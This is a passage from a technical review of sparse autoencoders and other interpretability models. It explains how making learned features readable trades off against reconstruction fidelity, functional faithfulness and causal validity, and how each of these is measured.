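# Readability and faithfulness in interpretability models: what is lost when learned features are made easier to read

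## Readable models of a model, and what it takes to intervene with them

An interpretability model is a machine-learning model that researchers train on the internal states of another neural network, called the target model, to re-describe those states in units that people can read. The target model is usually a language model. The most common interpretability model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose learned units are called latents. A researcher looks at the passages on which a latent is active, gives it a label such as "French text", and then uses it either to explain what the target model computes or to change the target model's behaviour. Training for accuracy alone does not particularly favour readable units, so researchers add penalties and limits that do. These readability constraints can make the interpretability model a less accurate account of the target model and make its latents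 less useful for changing the target model's behaviour.

Problems often appear when someone tries to use a latent to change the target model's behavior. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on French and almost nothing else, sets it to zero, and the model still writes French. The label may be correct, but the model may also represent French in other latents or in some part of its internal state that the SAE fails to capture, or the latent may track French without any later layer using it. Having several latents for the same language is common. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted 540 latents specific to a single language across fifteen languages in Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model, an average of 36 per language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific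 Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, removed French latents from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, removing the top two together damaged the model's French more than the combined damage from removing each separately, as one would expect if each can partly compensate for the other.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network has a vector of numbers called an activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Reading these activations neuron by neuron mostly fails because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations,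 English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks trained on artificial data. A feature is a property that the target model itself represents, and researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 500 dimensions has at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm when each feature is rare, because two overlapping features are seldom present at once.

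*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest possible case, storing two features in one number. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (0), and the stored number is the first feature minus the second. A positive number means that the first is present, and a negative number means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the result is zero and both look absent. This happens with probability *p*² and produces two errors, so the expected error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. When *p* is 1%, sharing the number gives one-fiftieth of the expected error. The readout must be non-linear, treating positive and negative values separately, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's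 variance, however rare the features are.

A neuron can be hard to interpret even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, every neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. In either case, the remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons.

Switching off a neuron with a clear label can have little effect on a model's predictions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responds to French text. Prediction loss, the average error in predicting the next token, rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

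### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Write *x* for the activation. The encoder computes a value for every latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

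Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active latents, each scaled by its value:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Whatever the rebuilt activation misses is the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

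$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

which is squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of latent activations. The squared error serves fidelity. The sum serves readability, though only indirectly: it pushes most latents to zero on any given token, so that a person has a short list to look at, and nothing in the loss measures whether anyone can understand the list. Sparsity also does some necessary mathematical work. With more directions than dimensions, there are endlessly many ways to write the same activation as a sum, and the preference for few active latents is what picks one out. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could make the penalty meaningless by lengthening every direction and shrinking every value.

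The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active and more of the activation in the error term. The penalty also makes the values of the active latents too small, a side effect called shrinkage.

The loss has no term for how the target model uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check on its label. But squared error weights each direction by how much it varies, and a direction that varies a lot may have little effect on the target model's behaviour.

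The sum of activations is one readability constraint among many. The survey by Shi and colleagues and a critical review of 138 SAE studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, between them cover most of the kinds now in use:

- Magnitude penalties charge for the total activation of the latents, as in the loss above.
- Count limits keep the *k* largest latents on each token (TopK), or share a budget across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK).
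- Thresholds silence a latent below a learned level (JumpReLU).
- Gates separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size (Gated SAE).
- Nested dictionaries make the earliest latents rebuild the activation without the later ones (Matryoshka SAE), which reduces absorption, the takeover of part of a broad latent's job by a narrow one.
- Parent-child gates arrange specific latents under general ones.
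- Smoothness terms favour latents that change slowly from one token to the next.
- Auxiliary losses and special initialisations keep latents from falling permanently silent.

Like an SAE, a transcoder has sparse latents, but researchers train it to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, and its latents describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe a state.

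A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into text, and the second turns the text back into an activation. The text is the readability constraint, because the second model has no access to anything the text leaves out.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers change a target model through its latents in three common ways. Before any of them, they must decide what to do about the error term. If they swap the activation for an edited reconstruction, they throw away *e* at the same time, and the change they then measure mixes the edit with the SAE's own failures. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error in place:

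$$x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

where $f'_i$ are the edited values. This isolates the edit, although the resulting activation may still be unlike anything the target model produces by itself.

Steering adds a latent's direction to the activation as the model runs, to produce the behaviour that the latent's label names. Andrylie and colleagues steered many latents and layers at once, adding each latent's direction multiplied by its largest observed value and by a chosen strength. Greater strength made text in the intended language more likely, but also made more of the text incoherent. A label is a poor guide to the effects of steering because it usually summarises the inputs on which a latent is active, whereas the effects depend on what later layers do with the added direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence that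 identifies what a latent appears to represent does not show how changing it will affect the rest of the model. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tabulated how steering each of a set of concepts affected all the others. Steering with every SAE tested changed the intended concept and also, to a significant degree, unrelated ones.

Ablation removes a latent's contribution, to see what the target model does without it. The simplest version sets the latent to zero. Deng and colleagues used directional ablation, which subtracts everything in the activation that lies along the latent's direction:

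$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length one. This is the more drastic operation, because overlapping latents and the error term may also have a component along that direction, and that goes too. For an ablation to have the effect that the label suggests, the latent must be something the later layers use, and the model must have no adequate substitute for it. It helps if the latent does nothing else. In six of the layers that Deng and colleagues examined, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, so removing "French" there removed some Spanish.

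A large effect can also be misleading. In one run reported in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), ablating a family of latents moved the model's output by about 10 degrees, but the shift came from one latent in the family that was critical to reconstruction and had failed the tests for a clean concept.

Patching copies a value from one run of the target model into another. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) describes a clean run, a corrupted run in which a few changed words lead to a different answer, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted run with one internal state restored from the clean run. The effect credited to that state is the rise in the probability of the original answer from the corrupted run to the patched run. With an SAE, the researcher can restore one latent's value and leave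 the rest of the state unchanged.

Besides a good label, patching needs an edit that acts along a route the model ordinarily uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample due to Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines two parts. One part varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers, while the other strongly affects the output but is ordinarily dormant. The clean and corrupted runs differ along the combined direction because of the part that tracks the concept. Restoring the clean value shifts the activation along the whole direction, including the dormant part, and this changes the answer. The experiment appears to succeed, but the signal has travelled along a path that carried nothing before the researcher intervened.

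Some latents can still be used to intervene on a model. Bricken and colleagues studied one that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its value is high. Ablating the latent worsened the model's predictions of Arabic characters, and pinning it at its maximum on an unrelated prompt changed the output in line with its label. However, the latent missed some instances of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic latent was active on exactly those instances.

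### Four properties that can come apart

People often call an interpretability model "good" or "faithful" when they have only one of four things in mind.

Readability is how well a person, or a language model acting as judge, can say what a latent means and predict when it will be active. Readable latents can still give very poor reconstructions. Suppose λ is so high that only one latent is active on each token, and that latent indicates the language of the text. The latent is easy to interpret, but nearly everything else about the token is left in the error term.

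Reconstruction fidelity is how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. A reconstruction can have high fidelity and still change the target model's behaviour. For example, an SAE might recover 99% of the variance in the activations but miss the direction that later layers use to choose the reply's language. A model running on that reconstruction may answer a French question in English. There is evidence that SAEs devote many latents to directions that have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues report a case, from work by Braun and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to take the target model's outputs into account used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the target model's output.

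Functional faithfulness is how little the target model's outputs change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It tests all the latents together, so it doesn't show what any one of them does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an SAE trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. Such an SAE could represent both with one latent. The reconstruction would preserve the outputs very well on similar text, and a researcher might reasonably label the latent "nurse", but turning it down could then change the pronouns in the model's output.

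Causal validity fails in that case, meaning that changing a latent does not change the target model's behaviour in the way the latent's description implies. Interventions depend on causal validity, but the usual way of scoring labels does not measure it. Most such scores measure whether an explanation predicts when a latent is active, a procedure that *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls "entirely correlational". Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, warn more generally that a model need not use the information it encodes. They cite language models that encode grammatical tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the task.

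Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for causal validity, that is, for a latent playing a role in the model's own computation. A change in behaviour without adequate controls is weak evidence, and a targeted edit with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence adds controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. They note that a latent can be useful for control even when the account of its mechanism is wrong, so successful steering does not establish causal validity.

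Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a useful decomposition are close to this division. People should be able to interpret when each latent is active, its downstream effects should be interpretable and consistent with that reading, and the latents together should account for a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the target model's loss. These criteria correspond to readability, causal validity and functional faithfulness. They leave out reconstruction fidelity, the only one of the four properties that the basic SAE loss optimises directly. Much of the later evidence concerns how well reconstruction fidelity serves as a stand-in for these criteria.

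### Older statements of the tension

The conflict between a readable account and an accurate one is older than SAEs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote it down as an optimisation problem. Their method, LIME, explains a single prediction of any classifier *f* by fitting a much simpler model *g* that behaves like *f* in the neighbourhood of that one input *x*:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

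The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the input, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and Ω measures the complexity of *g*. For text, LIME deletes words at random, records the classifier's response to each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Ω is infinite if the explanation uses more than *K* words and zero otherwise, so the reader never has to take in more than *K* words.

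Like the SAE loss, LIME's loss combines unfaithfulness and complexity. But LIME's unfaithfulness term compares outputs, whereas the basic SAE's compares activations, so LIME at least targets behaviour directly. It is not meant to describe the classifier's internal workings. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that the choice of readable units limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of important image patches will explain why.

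Many researchers still use the terms Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They thought it dangerous to confuse the two, as when a judge is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

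Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it but learn nothing about the model's reasoning. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme examples to show the tension between faithfulness and plausibility. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but helps nobody, while a list of the reasons people give for their own answers is perfectly plausible but has nothing to do with the model.

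Readability, as the term is used for latents, is somewhat more demanding than plausibility, because a label has to predict when the latent is active and can turn out to be wrong. It still describes only the latent's activity, not its effects. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be completely faithful, and asked for graded measures to determine when one is faithful enough to use. Researchers have not settled on such a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

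*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at the AI company Anthropic that built the readability constraint into the target model itself. The researchers replaced the function that computes each neuron's output with SoLU, which multiplies a layer's values by their softmax, a set of positive weights that sum to one and are greatest for the largest values. Large values then suppress small ones. The values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and a pattern spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should make the network less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

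With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU to rescale the layer's values restored performance, and the neurons still looked more readable than those in ordinary models. In a blinded comparison, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They found such a rule for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models of up to 40 layers, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the gain was much smaller, at 42% compared with 33%.

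The normalisation step appears to have restored the unreadable features. A feature spread over many neurons comes out of SoLU very small, and if nothing larger is present, the rescaling makes it big again. To test this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalisation. The check was informal and unblinded, but the result fits the loss and recovery of performance. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to read while hiding others, and warned that someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything. They later became more pessimistic about their readability measure too, because a neuron can appear to represent one feature at its strongest activations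 but respond to a mixture at weaker ones.

Bricken and colleagues later tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron responds to only one feature, but falls to ln 2 (about 0.69) if it responds to two without distinguishing between them. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, however sparse the network is. Squared reconstruction error does not necessarily have this bias, which was one of their reasons for leaving the target model unchanged and applying the sparsity penalty in a separate autoencoder.

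## How readability, fidelity and steering success are measured

Since the SAE is separate from the target model, researchers can, at least in principle, measure fidelity and function by running the target model with and without the reconstruction and comparing the results. Readability is harder to measure because it depends on a reader. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so the reader is usually another language model.

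### Descriptions and judges

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, follow what has become the standard procedure. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then acts as judge. Given new passages, some that activate the latent at various strengths and some drawn at random, it uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, define the score as the share of correct predictions:

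$$\text{readability score} = \frac{A + R}{M}$$

Here *A* is the number of activating passages that the judge correctly accepts, *R* is the number of other passages that it correctly rejects, and *M* is the total number of passages. If half the passages activate the latent, guessing scores about 0.5.

The score depends heavily on which non-activating passages are used. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" is too broad, but it did well under an earlier scoring method that rewarded recall (the share of activating passages that a description covers) much more than precision (the share of covered passages that activate the latent). The same mistake can occur when the non-activating passages are chosen at random. If the judge is given ten activating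 passages and ten random ones, every activating passage contains "stop" and very likely none of the random ones do, so the description would very likely score twenty out of twenty. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

Sort tests replace random text with harder controls, passages that belong to other latents, and the judge has to pick out the passages that fit the description. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses a similar test. Its judge, a seven-billion-parameter model, writes a one-line description from 12 activating passages, then classifies 8 new activating passages and 8 passages that strongly activate randomly chosen other latents. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups. Because every passage is a clear example of something, the judge can't succeed just by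 separating striking text from ordinary text. But few randomly chosen latents have anything to do with the word "stop", so the overly broad description would probably still pass. Catching it would require decoys from latents with similar meanings.

Noroozi and colleagues test each latent on the passages that activate it most strongly, whereas Karvonen and colleagues sample passages across a range of activation strengths. A latent that represents one thing when strongly active and a mixture when weakly active should therefore look more consistent in the first test. Both tests treat a latent as either active or inactive, so a description can score perfectly without predicting how active the latent will be.

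A high average automated interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found what the target model learned. Heap and colleagues (2026) got similar scores from trained transformers and transformers with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

### Variance explained and unexplained

The usual measure of reconstruction fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, which some papers call normalised mean squared error:

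$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Normalized reconstruction error is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$. As *Mind the Tail* (2026) explains, zero means a perfect reconstruction and one means a reconstruction no better than the mean. Variance explained is one minus this number. Dividing makes layers easier to compare, because raw squared error grows with the size of the activations, which are much larger in some layers than in others.

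Papers do not all compute the same thing under these names. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance through the variance of the error in each coordinate *j*:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

If a reconstruction is wrong by the same vector on every token, its error has no variance, so it scores a perfect 1 on this formula even though its FVU is above zero. Some papers also report cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the original and the reconstruction. If an SAE shrinks every activation to half its length, cosine similarity is still 1, but the FVU is 0.25, assuming the mean activation is zero.

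None of these measures accounts for which part of the activation is missing. For example, suppose an activation has only two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first, which later layers don't use, and 1 along the second, which they do. An SAE that reproduces the first perfectly and replaces the second with its average has an FVU of 1/100, so it explains 99% of the variance. But it removes any behaviour that depended on the second direction, because later layers receive the same value along it on every token. An SAE that instead reproduces the second and averages the first would leave 99% of the variance unexplained without changing the target model's output. Training on squared error strongly favours the first SAE.

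Real models are not this extreme, but some cases come close. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce particular words. They then split the vectors for a set of concepts into two parts, one built from a few of these directions and the other containing the remainder. The first part typically held only 6–7% of a vector's variance.

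To compare the two parts, the researchers prompted the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They edited the activations to swap that item for another of the same kind, scaling all the edits to the same size. Swapping along the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the other 93% of the vector. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on output words, so the small part should have some advantage on a naming task. Still, a reconstruction could keep more than 90% of a concept's variance and lose nearly all of the model's ability to report the concept.

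There is also direct evidence that SAE errors are unevenly spread. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error term from the original activation. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. An SAE with an FVU of 10% therefore probably reconstructs some parts of the activation less accurately than others.

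FVU can also be very low for an SAE that explains nothing. Karvonen et al. and Gao et al. both point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one latent active per token, but its list of latents would have no structure worth studying. FVU comparisons are fairest between SAEs with about the same number of latents and the same L0.

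### Splicing the reconstruction into the target model

To measure functional faithfulness, researchers run the target model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there. They then compare the predictions with those of the unmodified model. One comparison is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

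*P*(*t*) is the probability the original model assigns to *t* as the next token, and *Q*(*t*) is the probability after the splice. The divergence is zero only if *P* and *Q* agree on every token. Researchers average it over many positions in the text.

The other comparison uses the target model's prediction loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Researchers usually turn it into a score called loss recovered:

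$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

$L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{splice}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. The score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activation does. *VASAE* (2026) notes that a reconstruction can do worse than zeroing and score below zero.

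Loss recovered is easy to misread because it depends partly on how much ablating the layer raises the loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 12.0 when the layer is ablated and to 3.2 when the reconstruction is spliced in. The score is 8.8/9.0, or 97.8%, which sounds nearly perfect. But perplexity rises by 22%, from 20.1 to 24.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the effective number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If ablating the layer had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same splice would score 1.8/2.0, or 90%, for the same increase in loss.

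The score therefore depends partly on how much the loss rises when the activation is set to zero. This is a particular problem for SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, because setting it to zero wipes out everything the earlier layers computed. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and got a score of 98.2%, but the spliced model's loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They prefer to report this equivalent compute. Loss recovered is reliable for ranking SAEs on the same layer and text, since the other two losses are then fixed, but much less reliable for comparisons between layers or models.

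Loss recovered can detect damage that would be missed by looking only at the most influential directions. Noroozi and colleagues divided the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B into 1,536 directions with a strong average effect on the final layer and 768 with a weak one. Deleting the weak directions, without using an SAE, reduced loss recovered to 95% in one layer and 92% in another. Because the measure is generous, these are substantial drops for directions with little average effect. Noroozi and colleagues suggest that some of these directions may matter in specific contexts or at intermediate layers.

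Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL divergence to loss because loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives probability 0.4 to the correct token, 0.5 to a second and 0.1 to a third, and the splice swaps the last two probabilities. The loss is unchanged, so loss recovered would be 100%, but the model's top prediction is now different and the KL divergence is 0.64.

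Whether an SAE should reproduce all such differences is debatable. One reader of Gurnee's post replied that changes among the wrong tokens might be noise that an explanation is better off ignoring. The measures can also move in opposite directions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions improve next-token predictions, so its loss recovered would be above 100%. Yet with 64 latents active, its normalised error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and its KL divergence was about four and a half times as high. *ScopeSAE* attributes this to the removal of parts of the activation that don't help to predict the next token, not to a degraded reconstruction. That may be fine for someone who wants better predictions, but the higher KL divergence is a loss of faithfulness for someone who wants to know what the original model computes, including its mistakes.

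### Reconstruction errors compared with random errors

In 2024, Gurnee tested whether the distance between an activation and its reconstruction is a good guide to the damage done. If it is, two errors of the same size should do about the same damage. The test used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and about two million tokens of text. One run replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, and another replaced it with a random point at the same distance from the original.

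On the residual stream, the SAE errors raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, depending on the layer, and raised loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, where the KL ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. A build-up of errors across the text did not explain it either, since most of the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. For individual tokens, many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random error, but others were far worse.

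Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological but had no firm explanation, and several readers suspected that the random errors were the unusual ones. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random error puts, on average, only 1/768 of its squared length along any given direction. It therefore hardly changes the activation along the few directions that later layers depend on. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and SAE errors may well too.

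Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the original gap. For a fairer comparison, they then generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, took the difference between two of them, and moved the original activation in that direction by the size of the SAE error. The resulting KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstruction, and nearly the same in layer 6. Differences between two real activations gave similar results. The match still varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstated the result when they later wrote that the effect disappears under this comparison.

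On this evidence, SAE errors are not especially harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2 small, and uniform random noise is unusually harmless. This does little to support squared error as a measure of faithfulness, because two errors of the same size can still differ severalfold in their effect. Engels and colleagues also looked for a particularly harmful component in the errors. They separated the part a linear map could predict from the part it couldn't, and found that each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

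### Ablation effects and side effects

All of these splicing tests treat the SAE as a whole. To measure the effect of one latent, researchers pick a number *m* that summarises the behaviour of interest and compare its value with and without the latent:

$$\text{ablation effect}_i = m(x - f_i d_i) - m(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ its direction, and the rest of the activation, including the error term, stays as it was. To ablate to an average instead of zero, one subtracts $(f_i - \bar{f}_i)\,d_i$. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studies how Gemma 2 2B chooses verb forms after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". For this kind of task, *m* can be the model's raw score for the plural verb minus its score for the singular one. The patching version sets the latent to the value it has on a different prompt:

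$$\text{patching effect}_i = m\big(f_i \leftarrow f_i^{\text{other}}\big) - m\big(f_i\big)$$

If a latent has the value 1 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", its effect is the change in *m* when the first prompt runs with the latent set to 2. Measuring this separately for every latent takes too long, so researchers often approximate it by multiplying the change in the latent's value by the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes as that value changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for all latents. The approximation assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole edit. In the LessWrong post, it correlated almost perfectly with the true effect for the error terms of the residual stream, though it blurred some differences between them.

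An ablation effect measures only the behaviour that *m* describes. Removing a latent could change the verb as predicted and also change the topic of the next sentence, but the measured effect would be the same as if only the verb had changed. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure whether ablating a latent changes the scores of only a few output tokens or of many. With large edits, the model may also be responding to a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that some experiments multiply latent values by as much as 15, often without testing whether the resulting activations are realistic.

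RAVEL, a test due to Huang and colleagues that Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, builds side effects into the score. The aim is to change one fact about an entity without disturbing the others, for example to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They then decode the result, put it back into the model and check the completions:

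$$\text{RAVEL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Cause measures how often the intended fact changes as it should, and Isolation measures how often the other facts stay the same. An average of the two near 0.5 is hard to interpret without the separate scores. An edit that does nothing gets 0.5 because it has perfect Isolation but no effect. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also gets 0.5, because it changes the intended fact along with all the others.

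RAVEL is closer to measuring causal validity than a plain ablation effect is, but training selects the latents in the mask without using their descriptions. A high score therefore shows that some set of latents controls the country separately from the language, but it does not show whether a latent labelled "located in Japan" belongs to that set.

Karvonen and colleagues also introduce two ablation-based scores that don't require running the target model. Targeted probe perturbation trains a simple classifier (a probe) to detect each of several concepts, sets the latents most relevant to one concept to zero, and checks whether that concept's probe loses accuracy while the others keep working. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to rely partly on gender when identifying professions, and tests whether zeroing a few latents makes it rely on profession alone. Both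 scores measure how well the latents separate concepts, but not what the target model does with those concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either to evaluate SAEs.

### The AxBench steering score

Steering needs a measure of its own because it is easy to produce a behaviour by wrecking everything else. If the chosen strength is high enough, a latent for cake may get the model to write "cake" over and over. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, guards against this by having a judge model rate each steered response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contains the intended concept (*C*), whether it follows the user's instruction (*I*) and whether it is fluent (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

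$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 3/2.5, or 1.2. If any rating is zero, the score is zero. An ordinary average would give the same response 1.33, but it would give equal credit to a fluent answer that follows the instruction and ignores the concept completely (0, 2 and 2). An unsteered model could then score as well as a successfully steered one.

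The best steering strength differs from latent to latent, so it has to be chosen for each one using data separate from the final test. For each concept, Wang and colleagues generate responses to ten instructions at six strengths, use five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and report the score on the other five. Because the score covers only the chosen strength, a latent that works only within a very narrow range of strengths can score as well as one that works at nearly any strength.

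A score of zero also doesn't show why steering failed. A latent that does nothing and a latent that makes every response gibberish both score zero, although the second might work with weaker steering. Averaging over prompts loses more detail. A latent that scores 1, 1 and 1 on every prompt has the same average as one that scores perfectly on half the prompts and zero on the rest.

The score also depends on the latent's description. If the judge takes the intended concept from a wrong description, the latent will score badly even if it reliably steers the model towards something else. For example, a latent described as "French text" might make the model write about France in English. It would get a low concept rating, and the rating alone would not show whether the latent steers poorly or is wrongly described.

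## What theory and artificial data say about readability constraints

A latent with an accurate description can still have little effect when a researcher ablates it or steers with it, and sometimes the training loss alone explains why. In simple cases, one can assume a set of features and work out by hand which latents minimise the loss. Researchers check these answers by training SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose, so they can compare every latent with those features.

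### Shrinkage

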